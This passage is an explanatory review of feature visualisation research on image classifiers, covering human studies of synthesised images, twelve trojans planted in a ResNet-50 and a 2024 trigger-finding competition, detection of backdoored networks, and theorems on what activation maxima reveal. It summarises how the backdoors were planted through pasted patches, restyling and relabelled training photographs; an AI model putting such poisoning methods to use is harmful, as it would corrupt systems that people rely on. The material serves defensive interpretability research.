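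### A patch too large for the claim

The 90-pixel patch is poorly suited to testing the distinction that motivated the experiment. In many photographs of a dog, a square that wide would cover the eyes and most of the face. A participant would then choose the same copy whether they believed, correctly, that the unit detects eyes or, wrongly, that it detects faces. Such trials could not reveal an advantage of synthesised images, even if the images conveyed the cause perfectly. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed size and shape limit how precisely a patch can cover the important part, and suggest more complex interventions. Researchers could, for example, erase only the eyes and fill the gap with fur.

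Grey or coloured squares also don't occur in ordinary photographs, so the network might have reacted to the patch itself. Zimmermann and colleagues compared the network's five most likely categories with and without the patch, and these overlapped for 97.8% of the images. The patches therefore probably didn't disrupt the network as a whole, but they could still have affected single units, because a unit that detects edges could respond to the border of the square.

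All 18 units came from GoogLeNet, and one method produced all the synthesised images. Fel and colleagues later reused the task with other networks and a newer method. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also describes that later study, and warns that testing one neuron at a time may not be advisable. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features, so its reference images may not show the one that excites it in the query photograph, as in the earlier prediction task.

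A researcher can also test directly on the network what drives a unit. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a method that starts from a guess about what a neuron detects, builds input images to fit the guess and measures whether the activation changes as expected. For unit 743, this could mean comparing yellow-and-black stripes with the same stripes in other colours. A synthesised image would then only have to suggest a good guess. Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment required more of the images, and it did not measure how often people's guesses were worth testing.

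Knowing what drives a unit is not enough to know what the unit does for the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats these as separate questions and cites earlier findings that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for the task. For example, a person could predict the effect of every patch on unit 743 without knowing whether switching the unit off would change the network's label for any photograph.

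## Do synthesised images help people find flaws they do not know about?

In the tests on inner units, photographs helped people at least as much as synthesised images did. Synthesised images are more likely to outperform photographs when people are searching for unknown flaws, because an optimiser can produce a trigger that appears in none of the available photographs.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues planted twelve trojans in a single network and measured how often people could identify their triggers from synthesised images. Because the experimenters had planted the flaws themselves, they knew the right answers.

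### Twelve trojans and an eight-way choice

Casper and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it for two more passes through data that they had tampered with. The trojans are of three types:

- Four **patch trojans** respond to a small picture pasted anywhere in the photograph: a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star or a strawberry. The patches measured 64 by 64 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. The researchers blurred the edges so that the network couldn't simply learn to look for a sharp border.
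- Four **style trojans** respond when a program repaints the whole photograph in the colours and textures of another picture, such as jaguar fur, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain.
- Four **natural-object trojans** respond to a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut that happens to be in the photograph. The researchers planted these by changing the labels of about 1 in 1,500 training photographs for each object.

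Two of the patch trojans and two of the style trojans each work on only one kind of photograph. For example, the green star produces "orangutan" only in photographs of wallets, and the strawberry produces "goose" only in photographs of red wolves. The patch and style trojans changed the network's answer in 82% to 100% of photographs with the trigger, but the natural-object trojans did so in only 31% to 43%. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

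Each participant saw ten images for each trojan and chose which of eight options they resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The options were pictures for the patch and style trojans and words for the natural objects. Casper and colleagues made the wrong options similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. They ran ten surveys, one for each of nine synthesis methods and one that showed the images from all nine together. Each survey had 100 participants, and nobody took more than one.

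In the surveys, the experimenters had already chosen the affected class and put the trigger among the options. The scores therefore measure how often people recognise a trigger after being directed to the right class, which is only the last step in finding an unknown flaw. In practice, someone inspecting an ImageNet classifier starts with 1,000 class units and doesn't know whether any of them is faulty.

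The surveys also had no group that saw natural exemplars. This hardly matters for the green star, because ordinary photographs are unlikely to show one on a wallet, but photographs might have revealed the four natural-object trojans. ImageNet already contained the photographs of forks that the researchers relabelled. At the same rate of 1 in 1,500, about 33 of the 50,000 validation photographs would contain a fork, and the network would label about ten of those "cicada". Someone looking through the photographs that the network wrongly labelled "cicada" might well notice the forks. The study therefore doesn't establish that synthesised images do better than photographs for these trojans.

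### Fourier and CPPN pictures of the same flaws

Four of the nine methods were forms of feature visualisation. They used either Fourier or CPPN pictures, made either for the affected class unit or for ten inner units connected with it. This is the only known experiment that compares how much Fourier and CPPN pictures help people. The table gives the average share of participants who identified the trigger.

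| Pictures shown | Patch | Style | Natural object | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier, inner units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier, class unit | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN, inner units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, class unit | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |

Casper and colleagues found no compelling evidence that Fourier pictures helped, as people who saw them did no better than guessing, whichever units the pictures were for. CPPN pictures of the class unit were among the best of the nine methods. With them, 97% of participants identified the smiley emoji, 83% the fork, 75% the clownfish, 73% the green star and 69% the apple. On the patch trojans, these CPPN pictures did better on average than any other method.

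The same method failed for other trojans. None of the 100 participants identified elephant skin or wood grain from CPPN pictures of the class unit, and only one identified the strawberry. Random guessing would have produced about 12 correct answers for each trojan, and the chance of no correct answers would be $0.875^{100}$, or about one in 600,000. The pictures must have led people towards a wrong option.

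Perhaps the pictures showed the class instead of the trigger. The "ice cream" unit, which has the elephant-skin trojan, still responds to ice cream. If the optimiser drew ice cream, participants would have chosen whichever option looked most like ice cream. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, who later worked on the same network, found that maximising a class score tended to bring out the ordinary features of the class, which obscured the trojans. In a real inspection, such a picture could do harm, because an inspector who saw ice cream in the picture for "ice cream" would conclude that nothing was wrong.

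Trojans that depend on the rest of the photograph pose a further problem for feature visualisation. A strawberry raises the "goose" score only when a red wolf is present. The optimiser starts from plain grey, so it would have to draw both the wolf and the strawberry before the strawberry had its full effect. CPPN pictures of the class unit averaged 47% on the eight trojans that work on any photograph, and 19% on the four that need a particular kind. One of those four, the green star, accounts for nearly all of the 19%, so dependence on the rest of the photograph doesn't always defeat the method.

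### Why CPPN pictures may have done better

The CPPN pictures' lead comes from half of the trojans. For the class unit, they scored higher than Fourier pictures on the smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, fork, apple and sandwich. Fourier pictures scored higher on the other six, but never above 35%, so neither kind helped much with those.

Casper and colleagues don't explain the difference, so what follows is conjecture. CPPNs may produce clear outlines more readily than fine texture, which would fit many of the results. Their pictures did best on five bold shapes in a few colours, and badly on jellybeans, elephant skin and wood grain. Clear shapes also suited the survey, because participants had to match the images to a picture or a familiar word. But strawberries and donuts have simple shapes too, and only 1% of participants identified the strawberry and 4% the donut, so simple shapes can't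 be the whole explanation.

The Fourier pictures may also have been worse because their settings were developed for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues had found that these settings worked poorly on other networks. A survey with better-tuned Fourier pictures of the same twelve trojans would show how much of the gap is due to the parameterisation itself.

### Why pictures of inner units helped less

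Casper and colleagues chose the inner units from the layer just before the output. They ran the validation photographs through the network, doubled the activation of one unit at a time, and kept the ten units that raised the affected class's score the most on average. The score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the activations $a_j$ in that layer,

$$s_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\,a_j + b_c,$$

so doubling $a_j$ adds $w_{cj}a_j$ to it. The procedure therefore picks the ten units with the largest values of $w_{cj}\bar{a}_j$, where $\bar{a}_j$ is a unit's average activation over the validation photographs.

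CPPN pictures of these units scored 24%, compared with 37% for pictures of the class unit. With Fourier pictures, both sets scored at the level of guessing, so those results can't confirm the difference. Casper and colleagues give two likely reasons for the lower score. A network probably recognises a trigger through a pattern of activity across many units, so a picture of any single unit may not show it. Most of the ten units also have little to do with the trigger, so their pictures distract from those of any units that do.

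The way the units were selected may be another reason. Ordinary validation photographs contain no green stars, so a unit that responds only to green stars has an average activation near zero and would never rank in the top ten. The procedure tends to select units that support the class in everyday photographs rather than the ones an inspector is looking for, which support it for an unusual reason. Technical failures made things worse. Casper and colleagues note in an appendix that, for some inner units, every run of the optimiser failed and participants saw a grey square.

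### How much twelve trojans can show

The score for one trojan comes from 100 people, so its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}},$$

which is at most 5 percentage points. For the green star, 73% has a standard error of 4.4 points, and a margin of two standard errors runs from about 64% to 82%. That is precise enough to distinguish success from guessing, but not to rank two methods that differ by a few points on one trojan.

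The choice of trojans introduces much more uncertainty than the number of people. The twelve scores for CPPN pictures of the class unit range from 0% to 97%, with a standard deviation of 39 points. If we treat the trojans as a random sample of possible flaws, the standard error of the 37% average is $39/\sqrt{12} \approx 11$ points. On the same assumption, CPPN pictures of the class unit lead Fourier pictures by an average of 26 points with a standard error of 11, so the data are compatible with a true lead from about 3 points to nearly 50. The 13-point gap between class units and inner units has a standard error of about 8 points, so another set of trojans could easily reverse it.

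These margins are still too narrow, because the twelve trojans aren't independent. The same research team chose them all and planted them in the same ResNet-50. The Fourier pictures might work better on another network.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that different questions or trojans could change the results. They also warn that a network tends to learn a trojan very strongly, so a real flaw may be much harder to find. A high score may therefore overstate how useful a method would be in practice. They say it is also unclear how much to conclude from a method's failure on their benchmark.

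Forced choice can also make a useless picture look informative. The images from TABOR, an older method for reconstructing triggers, looked essentially like noise, yet 45% of participants matched them to jellybeans. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise looked more like jellybeans than like the other options.

### Pictures made to fool the network

Most of the other methods make an image that has to affect the network's answer when placed inside a photograph of something else. An adversarial patch is a small picture optimised to make the network give a chosen answer when pasted into many different photographs. People identified 30% of the triggers from such patches. Robust feature-level adversaries, which Casper had developed with others in 2021, are patches made with an image generator. The optimiser changes the generator's internal activations instead of the patch's pixels, so the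 patches look more like real objects. People identified 47% of the triggers from these patches, the best score of any single method.

Casper and colleagues added two variants. One adjusts the generator's weights so that it can produce a range of patches, and it scored 42%. The other, SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings), returns real photographs and scored 39%. SNAFUE first makes ten synthetic patches and records how they activate the layer before the output. It compares these activations with those of 265,457 small natural images and selects the 300 most similar, leaving out any that the network already associates with the affected class, since these would only show what the class looks like. It then pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs and keeps the ten images that most raise the network's confidence in the wrong answer.

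A photograph is easier to describe than a synthetic patch, but SNAFUE can find a trigger only if something like it is in the collection. Even then, it can miss the trigger. When Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers themselves to the collection, only two of them made the final ten.

The generator-based patches did best on natural objects, where people identified 80% of the triggers. On the patch trojans they averaged 51%, compared with 62% for CPPN pictures of the class unit. The generator may have helped with forks and sandwiches because it had learned to draw realistic objects. Across all twelve trojans, the patches' ten-point lead over the CPPN pictures is about as large as its standard error, so the experiment doesn't show that fooling the network is generally better than feature visualisation.

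Participants who saw the images from all nine methods scored 49%. This pooled score is often quoted as the best single method's, but it is two points higher, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Pooling can even hurt. When participants saw ten CPPN images, 97% identified the smiley emoji, but only 70% did when those ten were mixed with 80 others. Taking the best method's score for each trojan gives an average of 72%. Casper and colleagues found it hard to predict which method would work on a given flaw, and the 23-point gap indicates how much people lose by not knowing which images to trust.

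None of the methods worked consistently on the style trojans. The 36 scores, from nine methods on four trojans, average 14%, barely above guessing. This may be because a style covers the whole photograph and has no outline of its own, and a patch has little room to show it. It's also possible that the methods drew the styles adequately and people failed to recognise them. A control group could settle this by answering the same questions about ordinary photographs repainted in each style. If they couldn't pick out the style either, the problem would be with the questions.

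### Flaws that nobody planted

SNAFUE also found flaws that a network had acquired by accident, which planted trojans are meant to stand in for. Casper and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-18 that they had not tampered with. Pasting a cat into a photograph of an envelope could make the network classify it as a "carton", and pasting young children into a photograph of a bicycle built for two could make it choose "tricycle". They attribute both errors to biases in the training photographs. They also knew of nine earlier attacks of this kind, including three from the activation atlas, that people had designed by hand after studying the networks. SNAFUE found working images for all nine.

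Most of the images it proposed were weak. The researchers ran 5,000 attacks between classes that the network tended to confuse, with ten natural images in each. Only 6.9% of these 50,000 images changed the answer as intended on at least half the photographs, compared with 10.4% of images cut from photographs of the intended class. In 100 attacks from clothing to traffic objects, where a mistake could matter for spotting pedestrians, only one of 1,000 natural images worked on at least half the photographs.

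At the end of this process, people look at the ten images and say what they have in common. That can be difficult even when the attack works. For two breeds of brown dog, SNAFUE returned images that shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and nobody could tell by looking which of these had fooled the network. These examples show that synthesis can help uncover real flaws, but the researchers did not measure how often people named the real cause of an accidental flaw.

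### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became a public contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on the security of machine learning. Entrants could submit pictures or text for the twelve known trojans, and 100 crowdworkers judged the submissions as before. In a second challenge, closer to real inspection, entrants had to identify the triggers of four more natural-object trojans in the network, using any method but without a list of options.

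The previous record with the crowdworkers was 49%. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Jieun Yun's team set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of the adjusted generator. Their method discourages patches that resemble the affected class, which keeps the generator from just drawing an orangutan for "orangutan". MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD) second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation, a newer form of feature visualisation, fourth.

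*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence community's TrojAI research programme, gives detailed scores for FEUD, the second-placed entry. FEUD synthesises a rough trigger, has a vision-language model describe it, and passes the picture and the description to a diffusion model, which redraws the trigger as a more natural image. Its twelve scores average 45%, below the 47% of the best single method in 2023.

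FEUD's individual results show how redrawing can go wrong. It described the sandwich trigger as a hamburger with lettuce and tomato, and 88% of participants chose correctly. It described the apple trigger as someone holding a blue and green object, and only 3% chose correctly. For the jaguar-style trojan, it described a dog standing in the grass. The affected class was vizsla, a breed of dog, so the method had probably drawn the class again, despite a penalty meant to prevent this. A diffusion model makes a mistaken description look as natural as a correct one, so the realism of the final picture doesn't indicate its accuracy. FEUD averaged 12.5% on the style trojans, exactly what guessing would give.

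In the second challenge, five entries made the following guesses.

| Secret trigger (affected class) | RFLA-Gen2 | TextCAVs | FEUD | Prototype Generation | SNAFUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon (lawn mower) | wooden spoon | spoon | spoon | spoon | spoon |
| Carrot (drum) | carrot | carrot | basket | carrot | barrel |
| Chair (coho salmon) | chair | chair | chair | chair | white dog |
| Potted plant (punching bag) | flowerpot | potted plant | potted plant | Christmas tree | boxing gloves |

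The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" as correct, so RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs each found all four trojans. FEUD and Prototype Generation found three. These results are impressive because the trojans were weak, changing the network's answer in only 18% to 40% of photographs with the trigger. They are also the best evidence that an expert can work out an unfamiliar trigger from synthesised pictures without choosing from a list. Some of the wrong guesses fit the affected class better than the trigger. For example, boxing gloves go with punching bags, and a barrel looks much like a drum.

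However, entrants knew that something was wrong with the class "lawn mower" and only had to find the trigger. They had also developed the methods themselves, had six months to work, and could win a share of $1,000 for each trojan they found.

TextCAVs needed no pictures at all. Angus Nicolson's method takes a word, such as "carrot", and uses CLIP to turn it into a direction $v$ in the space of the network's activations. The sensitivity of a class score $s_c$ to the word is then

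$$S_c(v) = \nabla_a s_c \cdot v,$$

where $\nabla_a s_c$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations $a$. A large positive value means that making the activations more "carrot-like" raises the score. Nicolson compared this value in the trojaned network with the value in an ordinary ImageNet network, and ranked the words by the difference. If "carrot" raises the "drum" score only in the trojaned network, it is a likely trigger.

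This success weakens the argument that finding an unseen trigger requires feature synthesis. TextCAVs can test a concept without photographs of it, and a list of words is much quicker to check than a set of ambiguous pictures. But the method can find only triggers that someone puts into words. A language model supplied the initial list, and a trigger with no name, such as an odd texture, would probably not be on it. A synthesised image could in principle show such a trigger.

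TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2, the two entries that found all four triggers, each compared the trojaned network with a clean one. An inspector might not have a clean version, and if the network came from an unknown supplier, one may not exist.

According to Casper and colleagues, the 2023 study and the competition together produced several methods that help people rediscover every patch and natural-object trojan. The methods still failed on the style trojans. The organisers suggest, as they did for the earlier failure, that either the methods can't show styles or crowdworkers can't recognise them.

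### Noticing that a network is abnormal

Before inspectors look for a trigger, they need a reason to suspect the network. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether visualisations of an abnormal network look different from those of a normal one. They used 12 normal ResNet-50s, which differed only in the random numbers used in training, and 24 abnormal ones. A program, not people, compared the pictures using LPIPS, a distance that agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity.

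One of their five methods was a form of feature visualisation called a caricature. It takes a photograph $x$ and synthesises a new image that excites one layer $f_\ell$ in the same way, only more strongly:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x'} \; f_\ell(x') \cdot f_\ell(x).$$

The other four were saliency methods, which highlight parts of a photograph. If $z$ is the picture from the network under test and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are those from the $n$ normal networks, the anomaly score is

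$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)},$$

where $d$ is the LPIPS distance. A score well above 1 means that the network's picture differs from the normal ones by more than they differ from each other. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 ordinary photographs, and over seven layers in the case of caricatures. They counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of every normal network.

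Caricatures detected all ten networks whose training had changed their behaviour drastically, for instance through training on noisy images. These are the least useful successes, since most of the ten also had noticeably lower accuracy and an ordinary test would have exposed them. Of the 14 networks with subtler flaws, caricatures detected seven:

- all six with a backdoor, which is another name for a trojan;
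- one of the four that had learned to rely on a class number printed in the corner of training images;
- none of the three that had never seen one of the classes, such as backpacks;
- not the one trained on photographs with blurred faces.

On backdoors, caricatures beat all four saliency methods, the best of which detected four of the six. But the 50 photographs contained no triggers, so the caricatures must have reflected some general difference in the backdoored networks. An inspector can learn from a high score on such photographs that something has changed, but not what.

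Denain and Steinhardt also checked whether the anomaly score was higher for the images on which a network misbehaved. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that an affected image scores higher than an unaffected one, so 50% is chance. For caricatures of the last layer tested, the AUROC ranged from 69% to 93% across the six backdoors. Caricatures of early layers were near chance, and so were most caricatures for the printed numbers and missing classes. The saliency methods reached 94% or more on every backdoor, although they had been worse at detecting the backdoored networks.

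Caricatures don't test the supposed advantage of synthesis over photographs. Each one starts from a photograph, so if the photograph has no number in its corner, the caricature is unlikely to add one. Pictures of class units don't start from a photograph and might have been better at revealing flaws. For example, if a network was trained without the backpack class, the picture of its backpack unit might have contained no recognisable backpack. Denain and Steinhardt didn't try this.

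### Triggers that only a program can use

Recent research on trojans has relied on synthesis without asking people to interpret the results. TrojAI tested a family of techniques called trigger inversion, which work backwards from a wrong answer to an input that causes it. A program then uses this reconstructed trigger to decide whether the network contains a trojan. According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the networks grew larger, though it needs a lot of computing.

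The TrojAI researchers developed FEUD because reconstructed triggers are often hard for people to interpret. Some have no identifiable features, and others combine recognisable features in ways that make no sense. A synthesised image can therefore help detect a flaw even when nobody can say what it shows. Evidence on how people interpret these images has grown more slowly. Colin and colleagues tested people on newer networks in 2026, but asked them to locate and describe features, not to find flaws.

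TrojAI also found that networks often develop weaknesses resembling trojans without any tampering. A network that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this much like a planted trigger. A program that flags such a network has found a real weakness, but the flag alone doesn't show whether someone planted it. An inspector who recognised grass in the reconstructed trigger would have a good idea of where the weakness came from.

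## In what ways can a synthesised image mislead?

When a picture is offered as an explanation, people use it to form beliefs about how a network handles ordinary photographs, so it has to do more than help a program flag a weakness. Those beliefs can be wrong even when the picture excites its unit very strongly. Some of what people recognise may come from the prior, as the Fourier and CPPN pictures showed, but the beliefs can also be wrong for several other reasons.

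### A high score by a different route

A picture made for the "cat" class unit can get a high "cat" score even if the network doesn't recognise it in much the same way as a photograph of a cat. Suppose a class score is the sum of five activations in the layer before. A photograph could score 10 by exciting all five units to a level of 2, while a synthesised image could score 10 by exciting just one of them to a level of 10.

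In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked how far the two routes agree in GoogLeNet. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and used Olah and colleagues' method to make ten pictures of each class unit. They then ran these pictures through the network, along with ordinary photographs that it labelled correctly. To compare two images at a given layer, they ranked the layer's activations for each image from lowest to highest and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. They used a sample because they estimated that comparing every pair of photographs in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years.

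A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because even photographs of unrelated things can produce somewhat similar activations. The researchers therefore placed each result on a scale between two reference values:

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{syn}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Here $\rho_{\text{syn}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of a class and its synthesised images, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the average for two photographs of the same class, and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ is the average for photographs of different classes. Suppose that in some layer the average correlation is 0.30 between two photographs of cats, 0.20 between a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane, and 0.21 between a photograph of a cat and a synthesised cat. Then $s = 0.1$, so in that layer the synthesised cats are hardly more similar to photographs of cats than photographs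 of aeroplanes are.

$s$ stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good synthesised image might differ from photographs in its edges and fine textures, which the early layers detect. But they argue that it should match photographs in the layers that respond to parts of objects, and the synthesised images mostly didn't. The later rise is weaker evidence than it looks that synthesised images and photographs share a route through the network, because the optimiser was maximising the output, so we should expect some agreement just before it.

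The result doesn't depend on using rank correlation, since two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. A reviewer suggested that the synthesised images might fail simply because they are unlike the training data. To test this, the researchers replaced the reference photographs, first with new photographs of the ImageNet classes and then with photographs of objects outside those classes. Photographs of the same kind of object still produced more similar activations than a photograph and a synthesised image did, except in the last few layers. A modest change of subject or source therefore doesn't explain the result. But the test doesn't cover images that look artificial, because both collections consist of photographs. Sketches of cats would have been a useful third comparison.

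A value near 0 could also be partly due to layout. The comparison matches activations position by position, so it gives a lower value when similar content appears in different places in the two images. Synthesised images often fill the frame with repeated fragments, whereas many photographs have one main object. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much the layout matters.

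A picture that correctly isolates a cause should also score below 1. Photographs of aeroplanes usually contain sky, which makes their activations more alike. If the "aeroplane" unit responds only to wings, a faithful picture would show wings without sky and lose that part of the similarity. A value near 0 is harder to explain this way, because wings should still make the picture more like photographs of aeroplanes than like photographs of pizza.

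A picture can also pass the check and still mislead people about what makes a unit respond. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network whose training photographs all show cows on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while its picture shows a realistic cow on grass. They therefore treat the check as a minimum requirement.

Geirhos and colleagues also suggest that the different routes may explain why people did better with photographs than with synthesised images in the prediction experiments. But those experiments used inner units, while the check used class units, which are at the end of the network. An inner unit in an early layer, such as a curve detector, has far fewer layers before it in which the routes of a synthesised image and a photograph could diverge.

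### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* offers a partial answer to the check. Its method starts the optimiser from a photograph $x_0$ and adds a penalty for changing the activations of a chosen layer $f_\ell$ too much. Leaving out the random transformations, which the program applies equally to both images, the formula is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; a(x) - \lambda\,\|f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0)\|.$$

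When *Feature Accentuation* repeated the similarity check for class units, ordinary synthesised images did badly again, but images that started from photographs passed. On average, these were even closer to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another, perhaps because the optimiser strengthens what the class has in common. This result depended on a moderate penalty strength $\lambda$. With no penalty, the activations drifted towards those of ordinary synthesised images, and with too strong a penalty, the later layers matched the class less well.

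Some of this similarity comes from the method itself, which starts with a photograph and penalises departures from it. Passing the check is therefore less impressive than it would be for a picture made from noise. The result does show that an image can have both a high score and photograph-like activations in an ordinary network.

Starting from a photograph can also mislead. When the researchers took a photograph of an iguana and maximised the "school bus" score, parts of the iguana came to look like a school bus. "School bus" was one of the classes that the original photograph inhibited most, yet an observer could easily conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in it. The researchers therefore hid the altered regions unless a heatmap showed that they had mattered to the score in the original photograph. They also acknowledge a conflict between realism and explanation, because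 exposing a false cue may require an image that is very unlike any photograph.

### What the peak leaves out

Even if the network treats a synthesised image exactly as it treats photographs, and the optimiser has found the true maximum, the image may not help a person predict the unit's response to a new photograph. Zimmermann's group raised this doubt in 2021, because we can infer little about the rest of a function from its peak.

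Take an "image" that consists of a single number between 0 and 1, and two units that respond to it as follows:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 0.1x & \text{if } x \le 0.9,\\ 0.09 + 9.1(x-0.9) & \text{if } x > 0.9.\end{cases}$$

Suppose two units both have their lowest activation, 0, at $x = 0$ and their highest, 1, at $x = 1$. Activation maximisation then produces the same image for both units, and minimisation also produces one image for both. But the first unit's activation rises across the whole range, while the second's stays low until $x$ is very close to 1. At $x = 0.9$, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.09.

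Someone who has seen only the two extremes can't tell which unit it is. Any prediction for $x = 0.9$ will miss one of the two values by at least $(0.9 - 0.09)/2 = 0.405$. They can't even say whether the activation will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem is very general. They imagine someone who has more information than any real visualisation provides: the exact image with the highest activation, the exact image with the lowest, and both activations. This person can always guess the midpoint of the range for every new image, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem says that no cleverer rule is guaranteed to do better. For any unit $f$ and any rule for making predictions, there is another possible unit $f'$ with the same extremes for which

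$$\max_x \bigl|f'(x) - \text{prediction}(x)\bigr| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

The proof uses a pair of units like the ones above. One stays at its minimum until halfway between the two extreme images, then rises to its maximum. The other reaches its maximum by the halfway point and stays there. At the halfway point, one unit is at its minimum and the other at its maximum, so a single prediction must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them. A second theorem uses the same pair to show that nobody can reliably tell whether a new image will bring the activation closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

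The paper's table shows how much a person would have to know about a unit in advance to predict its activation reliably from its extremes. It covers exact predictions, approximate predictions, and the easiest task, which is telling whether the activation is closer to the top or the bottom of its range. It isn't enough to know that the unit belongs to a neural network, that training minimised the network's average error, that the unit's function consists of straight pieces, or that the function never falls as the inputs rise. If the function is known to be convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, the guaranteed worst error shrinks only to a quarter of the range. A known limit on the function's steepness helps only with the easiest task, and only if the limit is low. All three kinds of prediction are reliable only when the function is known to be constant or a straight-line function of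 a single number.

It's surprising that straight-line functions of several numbers fail, since they are so simple. Consider images with two pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and two units:

$$u(x) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1(1-x_2), \qquad v(x) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9(1-x_2).$$

Two units, $u$ and $v$, both respond most to an image with a white left pixel and a black right pixel, and least to the reverse. Unit $u$ depends almost entirely on the left pixel and unit $v$ on the right, so for an all-white image, $u$'s response is 0.9 and $v$'s is 0.1. The image that maximises a unit's response shows the preferred value of each pixel but not how much each pixel matters.

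This failure depends on letting each pixel reach its limit. If the optimiser must keep the image's overall magnitude fixed, as Erhan and colleagues required in 2009, the best image is proportional to the weights. For unit $u$, the left pixel then stands out nine times as strongly as the right one. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty could make predictions reliable for such functions. So a restriction on the image can add information about a unit as well as distort its picture. However, deeper units aren't straight-line functions, and no comparable result exists for them.

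### How much the theorems matter in practice

The theorems deny a guarantee. They show that a misleading unit is always possible, which is different from showing that trained networks contain many of them. Geirhos and colleagues say openly that theirs is a worst-case analysis. They add that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, and we can see this from the one-number example. A single extra neuron is enough to turn a line into the function $g$:

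$$g(x) = 0.1x + 9\max(0,\, x - 0.9).$$

Nobody knows how often ordinary training produces units like this. Finding out would require a much better theory of which functions networks tend to learn in training, and the researchers leave the question open.

People's above-chance scores in the prediction experiments suggest that many real units behave better than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues reply that these scores don't contradict the theorems. If a person's way of reading pictures gives the right answer for one unit, it would fail for some other possible unit with the same picture, and the person can't know in advance which of the two they are looking at. This is mathematically correct, but a person makes this mistake only if the second unit occurs in a network. When experimenters drew units at random from real networks, people were right more often than not, at least for photographs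 at the extremes. Their near-chance scores for less extreme photographs are closer to the worst case that the theorems allow.

The theorems also give no reason to prefer natural exemplars to synthesised images because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, two simple functions can share their top five or ten photographs and behave very differently elsewhere. Photographs from every level of activation, such as those Cammarata and colleagues collected for the curve detector unit 379, provide the missing information by sampling the rest of the function.

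If simpler functions are easier to predict from their peaks, people should do better on units that are closer to straight-line functions. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units for which they had human scores. They started the optimiser from each unit's top 20 photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps, since the gradient of a straight-line function never turns. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to get better human scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 ($p = 0.001$).

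The relationship is modest, and it weakened when the researchers included all 512 steps. A second measure, based on how far the optimiser's whole path strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship (0.02, $p = 0.86$). Because the researchers tried several path lengths and two measures, their strongest result would probably be weaker in a fresh test, and they call it preliminary.

### One picture of a unit with many facets

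Even a unit that represents a single class has to respond to things that look very different. A "grocery store" unit should give a high score to rows of apples, to a cashier and to a shop front seen from the car park. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) call these the unit's facets in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. When the optimiser starts from noise, different parts of the image may develop towards different facets. The result can mix colours, scales and object parts in a way that resembles no photograph the unit responds to.

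They dealt with this by choosing the starting image more carefully. For each class in a version of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, they recorded a late layer's activations for about 1,300 training photographs. A program arranged the photographs on a flat map by similarity and divided the map into ten clusters. The researchers averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started the optimiser from that blurry average. For the "bell pepper" unit, the optimiser then produced separate pictures of a single red pepper, several red peppers and green peppers on the plant. The pictures for "bow tie" included ties on a white background, on people and on cats.

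The method needs photographs, so it loses some of the independence from a dataset that made synthesis attractive. The starting average also supplies the general layout of colours, and parts of that layout may remain in the finished picture without being important to the unit. The researchers set the number of clusters to ten by hand, so we can't tell how many facets a unit has by counting the pictures.

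A missing facet is also hard to interpret. When the optimiser started from a photograph of a stuffed or cut-open pepper, it produced what looked like a whole pepper. The network may never have learned to connect stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers may be so much more common in the training photographs that the optimiser produces them from almost any starting image.

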